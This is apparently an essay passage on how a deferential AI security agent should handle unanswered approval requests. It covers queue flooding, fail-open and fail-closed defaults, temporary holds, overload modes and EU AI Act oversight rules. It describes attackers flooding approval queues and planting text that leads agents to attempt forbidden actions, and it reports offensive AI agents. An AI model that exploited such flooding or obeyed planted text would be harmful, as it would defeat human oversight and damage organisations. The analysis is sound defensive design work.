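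Some users already make similar distinctions. Vorwerck describes engineers who go back to approving each action themselves when an agent works on live systems or reviews a colleague's code, and a manager who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Written permissions also help against flooding, because a person can decide on them before an attacker fills her queue.

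## What should a deferential AI do when nobody answers in time?

Filters and AI reviewers shorten the queue, but some requests will still go unanswered, so the designers of a deferential AI have to decide beforehand what happens to them. An attacker can exploit each of the obvious choices. If the AI goes ahead with unanswered requests (fail-open), an attacker can flood the queue to get a harmful action past the reviewers. Rejecting unanswered requests (fail-closed) means a flood can stop the AI from defending the network. Leaving them in the queue gives the intruder time, because the action stays blocked while the request waits.

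The two terms are easy to mix up. In network engineering, a firewall fails open when it breaks down and lets all traffic through. In an approval queue, the terms describe the proposed action, so a fail-open request to isolate a server cuts the server off if nobody answers in time.

### How fast intruders move

Waiting matters only if an intruder can use the time. The security companies CrowdStrike (2026) and ReliaQuest (2026) measure how long intruders take to get from the first machine to a second, which CrowdStrike calls breakout time. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time from first access to data theft in the fastest cases, which SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* explains are the fastest quarter. Criminals also specialise, with one group breaking in and handing over to another that does the damage. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher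 (2026) gives the time between the break-in and the handover.

| Measurement | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to reach a second machine (CrowdStrike, criminal groups) | 29 minutes | 48 minutes in 2024 |
| Average time to reach a second machine (ReliaQuest) | 34 minutes | 48 minutes in 2024 |
| First access to data theft, fastest quarter of cases (Palo Alto Networks) | 72 minutes | 285 minutes in 2024 |
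| Fastest data theft (ReliaQuest) | 6 minutes | Over 4 hours in 2024 |
| Median time to handover between groups (Kutscher) | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 |

The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

People usually need hours to contain an attack. ReliaQuest says that organisations can contain a threat in four minutes with automation but need 16 hours by hand. The comparison is rough, because ReliaQuest sells the automation and calls the 16 hours an average in one place and a maximum in another. But NCSA's analyst took almost three and a half hours from the first alert to cut off the hijacked database server, and Capita took 58 hours. An average intruder moves on in 29 minutes. The night analyst with 300 requests could finish five checks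 in that time, so she has less than a 2 percent chance of reaching the right server first.

AI has changed the pace of attacks more than the methods. Microsoft's latest annual report found that AI had cut the time taken by the steps after a break-in from days to minutes without introducing new kinds of attack, according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. A CrowdStrike executive told Columbus (2026) in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. In one Argentine healthcare network, an agent switched tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked its first attempt. In Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, agents did in under ten hours what would normally take human teams about two weeks.

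In September 2026 an AI agent took seconds to gain full control of the ticketing server at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a non-profit run by volunteers (Paganini, 2026, *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*). DIVD detected the attack in 19 minutes. It then took 19 hours to first respond and nine more to contain the attack, partly because the volunteers had to meet in person. A company with a night shift should respond faster, but detecting an attack quickly achieves little if nobody can act on it.

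Some intruders still leave people plenty of time to respond. Kutscher reports that the median intruder in 2025 stayed for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before, and that most successful break-ins still came from ordinary human and system failures. Even an AI-run attack can include a long pause. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reconstructs one in which the attacker started collecting passwords and keys within a minute but first used a stolen cloud key about an hour later. Anyone who saw the break-in when it began had that hour to cancel the stolen keys. Once the attacker had used the key, the agent needed only six minutes to copy a company database, which left almost no time to respond.

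### Blocking without asking at NCSA

NCSA already lets software take some defensive actions without approval. In 2020 it introduced a "black hole router", which temporarily blocks the addresses behind alerts, but only when the alerts match patterns that the centre trusts. Yang and colleagues found that about three quarters of the attacking addresses it blocked were active on only one day. A short block may therefore often be enough, although the block itself could be one reason the addresses stopped attacking.

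The router makes many mistakes even with these limits. It handled about 6.5 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, and about 2.5 million of them (39 percent) were benign triggers. Most wrong blocks probably do little harm because an outside machine only loses access temporarily, though on an open research network that machine could belong to a legitimate user.

In the attack on the database server, the intruder scanned at least 35 other machines inside the centre for more targets. The router blocked the scanning automatically, but the centre had not automated disconnection, so the server the intruder had already taken over stayed connected until an analyst cut it off.

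The first alert came because the server had contacted 250 outside machines in five seconds. A rule that isolated any server for four hours after such a burst would have cut this one off more than three hours earlier and kept it offline until the analyst acted. The rule would also be fairly hard for an attacker to trigger falsely, because they can't easily make a healthy server behave like this without first taking control of it.

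Blocking addresses is less effective against attackers who keep changing them. The agent in Clark's account sent 12 requests for stored secrets from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. Isolating the compromised machine or cancelling the stolen key would work however many addresses the attacker used, but both can disrupt the organisation's work, so people usually want to approve them first.

### What to do with 300 servers

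To compare the defaults, suppose that isolating a healthy server costs the company $1,000 an hour. Restricting it, so that it can exchange data only with the machines it usually connects to, costs $50 an hour. An intruder takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine and then does $1 million of damage. The table compares four rules on the night of 300 requests, assuming that the analyst checks them in random order and releases healthy servers as she goes.

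| If nobody has answered | Cost of disrupting healthy servers | The intruder's server |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the server connected | None | 98% chance that the intruder moves on first |
| Isolate it until someone releases it | $3.75 million | Isolated |
| Isolate it for an hour, then reconnect it | $290,000 | 96% chance that it reconnects unchecked |
| Restrict it until someone checks it | $190,000 | Can attack only its usual partners |

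Isolating everything costs far more than the break-in. The same rule makes sense on a quiet night, when taking one healthy server offline for eight hours costs only $8,000. Advance authority therefore needs a limit on how many servers the AI can isolate at once, but a flood can use up that limit too. If the AI may isolate ten servers and can't tell the 300 apart, it has about a 3 percent chance of isolating the right one. Restricting servers avoids much of this problem because it is cheap enough to apply to all 300, but it may not contain an intruder whose next target is one of the server's usual partners.

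A temporary hold lapses unless a person confirms it, so it keeps an unattended AI from shutting a healthy server down indefinitely. But it only delays an intruder who can wait. To be worthwhile, it has to give people enough time to find the compromised server. If p is the chance that a given server is compromised, q the chance that someone confirms this before the hold ends, L the damage from a break-out, c the hourly cost of isolation and T the length of the hold in hours, a hold is worth its cost when

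p × q × L > (1 − p) × c × T

In the flood, p is 1 in 300, so an hour's hold is worthwhile only if q is above 30 percent. One analyst checking requests one by one can get through 12 of the 300 in that hour, which makes q only 4 percent. If software could merge the requests into 30 groups that each take five minutes to judge, she would have a 40 percent chance of reaching the right group, and the hold would be worthwhile. The prices are invented, but a hold is a poor remedy if nobody has a faster way to search the queue.

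The length of a hold should depend on how long the organisation takes to respond in practice. A one-hour hold at NCSA would have ended well before the analyst acted, and one based on Capita's official target would have ended 57 hours too early. But if the AI can renew its own holds, an attacker who keeps staging feints can keep a healthy server offline. Renewal should therefore require a person's approval or new evidence from a system the server doesn't control.

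### Defensive and destructive actions

Isolating a server is a good candidate for advance authority because people can reverse it. Wiping the server and reinstalling its software is also defensive, but it destroys data and the evidence of what the intruder did. If the AI went ahead with a wipe whenever nobody answered, an attacker could use feints to make it destroy a company's records. The AI should therefore wait for approval before wiping a server, even if this causes some delay.

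Failing closed doesn't always slow the defence down. In the attack Unit 42 investigated, the intruder's agents tried to hide backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. Fixed rules protecting those files stopped them, and nobody had to notice the attempt or answer a request. Unit 42 recommends requiring several people to review changes to these files. It also recommends automated responses that cancel credentials, end login sessions, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts all at once. These responses can all be undone, but together they could stop a company from working, so an attacker might try to trigger them with decoy attacks.

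Reversibility also depends on who can still reach the controls. An AI that isolates the login system, or locks the account of the only analyst on duty, may leave nobody able to undo its mistake. The AI should not have advance authority to isolate or lock such systems and accounts, even though these actions are reversible in principle.

### Reserve reviewers and overload

The analyst could also call in a reserve reviewer, who is more useful for a single large decision, such as whether to restrict all 300 servers, than for working through the list. Clearing 300 requests in an hour at five minutes each would take 25 people, so one more can't do much. The AI should reach her by a separate channel, such as an automatic phone call, because the usual screen is full and the intruder may have access to the company's chat. She should then call the analyst on a number she already knows, since attackers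 also pose as colleagues.

Outside reserves may not be available when a company needs them. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, describes Greg Davison, who spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the incident-response firms he called were fully booked. This is one person's experience, but a wave of attacks will send many companies to the same few firms. A company's own reserve staff are less likely to be busy with another company's emergency.

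Another option is to declare an overload, during which the AI may do less than usual until the backlog clears. If holds last one hour and the analyst can check twelve requests an hour, a sensible trigger would be more than twelve waiting requests, because some holds would then lapse before the analyst could reach them. During the overload, the AI could still gather evidence and restrict servers, but it couldn't isolate more servers, delete anything or ask for wider permissions.

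An attacker can cause an overload, so an overload must never give the AI more freedom. But if an overload narrows the AI's powers, an attacker who only wants to disrupt the company can prolong it to keep the AI restricted. A person should therefore be able to end the overload, or lift its limits for one urgent action.

Some products do the reverse and hand work back to people when something goes wrong. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. This is a reasonable check on an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but it needs the same human attention that a flood uses up. A developer running ten agents could get ten handovers at once, and an attacker might provoke them by planting text that leads the agents to attempt forbidden actions.

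When Claude Code needs to ask someone but is running without a screen to do so, Anthropic has it end the process. That is a sensible default for a coding job, because somebody can restart it in the morning, but a defensive AI that stopped overnight would leave an intruder unopposed until then.

### Does advance authority weaken human control?

One view is that giving an AI any authority in advance erodes human control. A person who approved a rule in January hasn't judged the server that the AI isolates in November, so her approval may be little more than a formality. An attacker can also trigger the rule, and the outage could do more damage than the attacker planned. The black hole router's record supports this worry, because many of the alerts it acted on had innocent explanations. Permissions also tend to be broad and long-lasting, like exclusions in detection rules.

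The opposing view is that a person who sets limits beforehand has more control than one who approves requests under pressure. Beforehand, she can ask a server's owner what an hour offline would cost, test the rule on last month's alerts, and exclude machines the company can't do without. During the flood, she would have twelve seconds for each request. Individual approval can be a formality even without a flood, as it was for most of Anthropic's testers.

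The second view seems right for actions that are reversible, limited in number and hard to trigger from outside. The first is more convincing for anything else. Its point that permissions can remain after the reasons for them are gone applies even to isolation, so the AI's authority to act without an answer should expire, perhaps every three months, unless someone reviews how the AI used it and renews it.

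Control also depends on how quickly a person can take the authority back. Columbus suggests measuring how fast security teams can shut down their own agents. If shutdown takes an hour, an agent working at the attackers' pace of 1,500 commands an hour could do a lot of damage first, even with carefully written limits.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on that output too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how people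 use it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, giving an AI authority in advance to act when nobody answers seems compatible with the law if people can see what the AI is doing and reverse it. An approval queue too full for anyone to intervene in time would be harder to defend, because the law requires effective oversight.

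These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the trade federation Leaseurope. Even then, they may not cover the night analyst's AI. The stand-alone group includes AI used in critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes, but only if it is a safety component, and the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

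The safe-stop requirement is still a useful test for such an AI. If stopping the AI also lifts its holds, an analyst who stops it during a flood will reconnect the intruder's server. If only the AI can release the holds, stopping it could leave 299 healthy servers offline. Designers can avoid both problems by having the network equipment enforce the holds and their expiry times, so that holds remain in place when the AI stops and still end on schedule.
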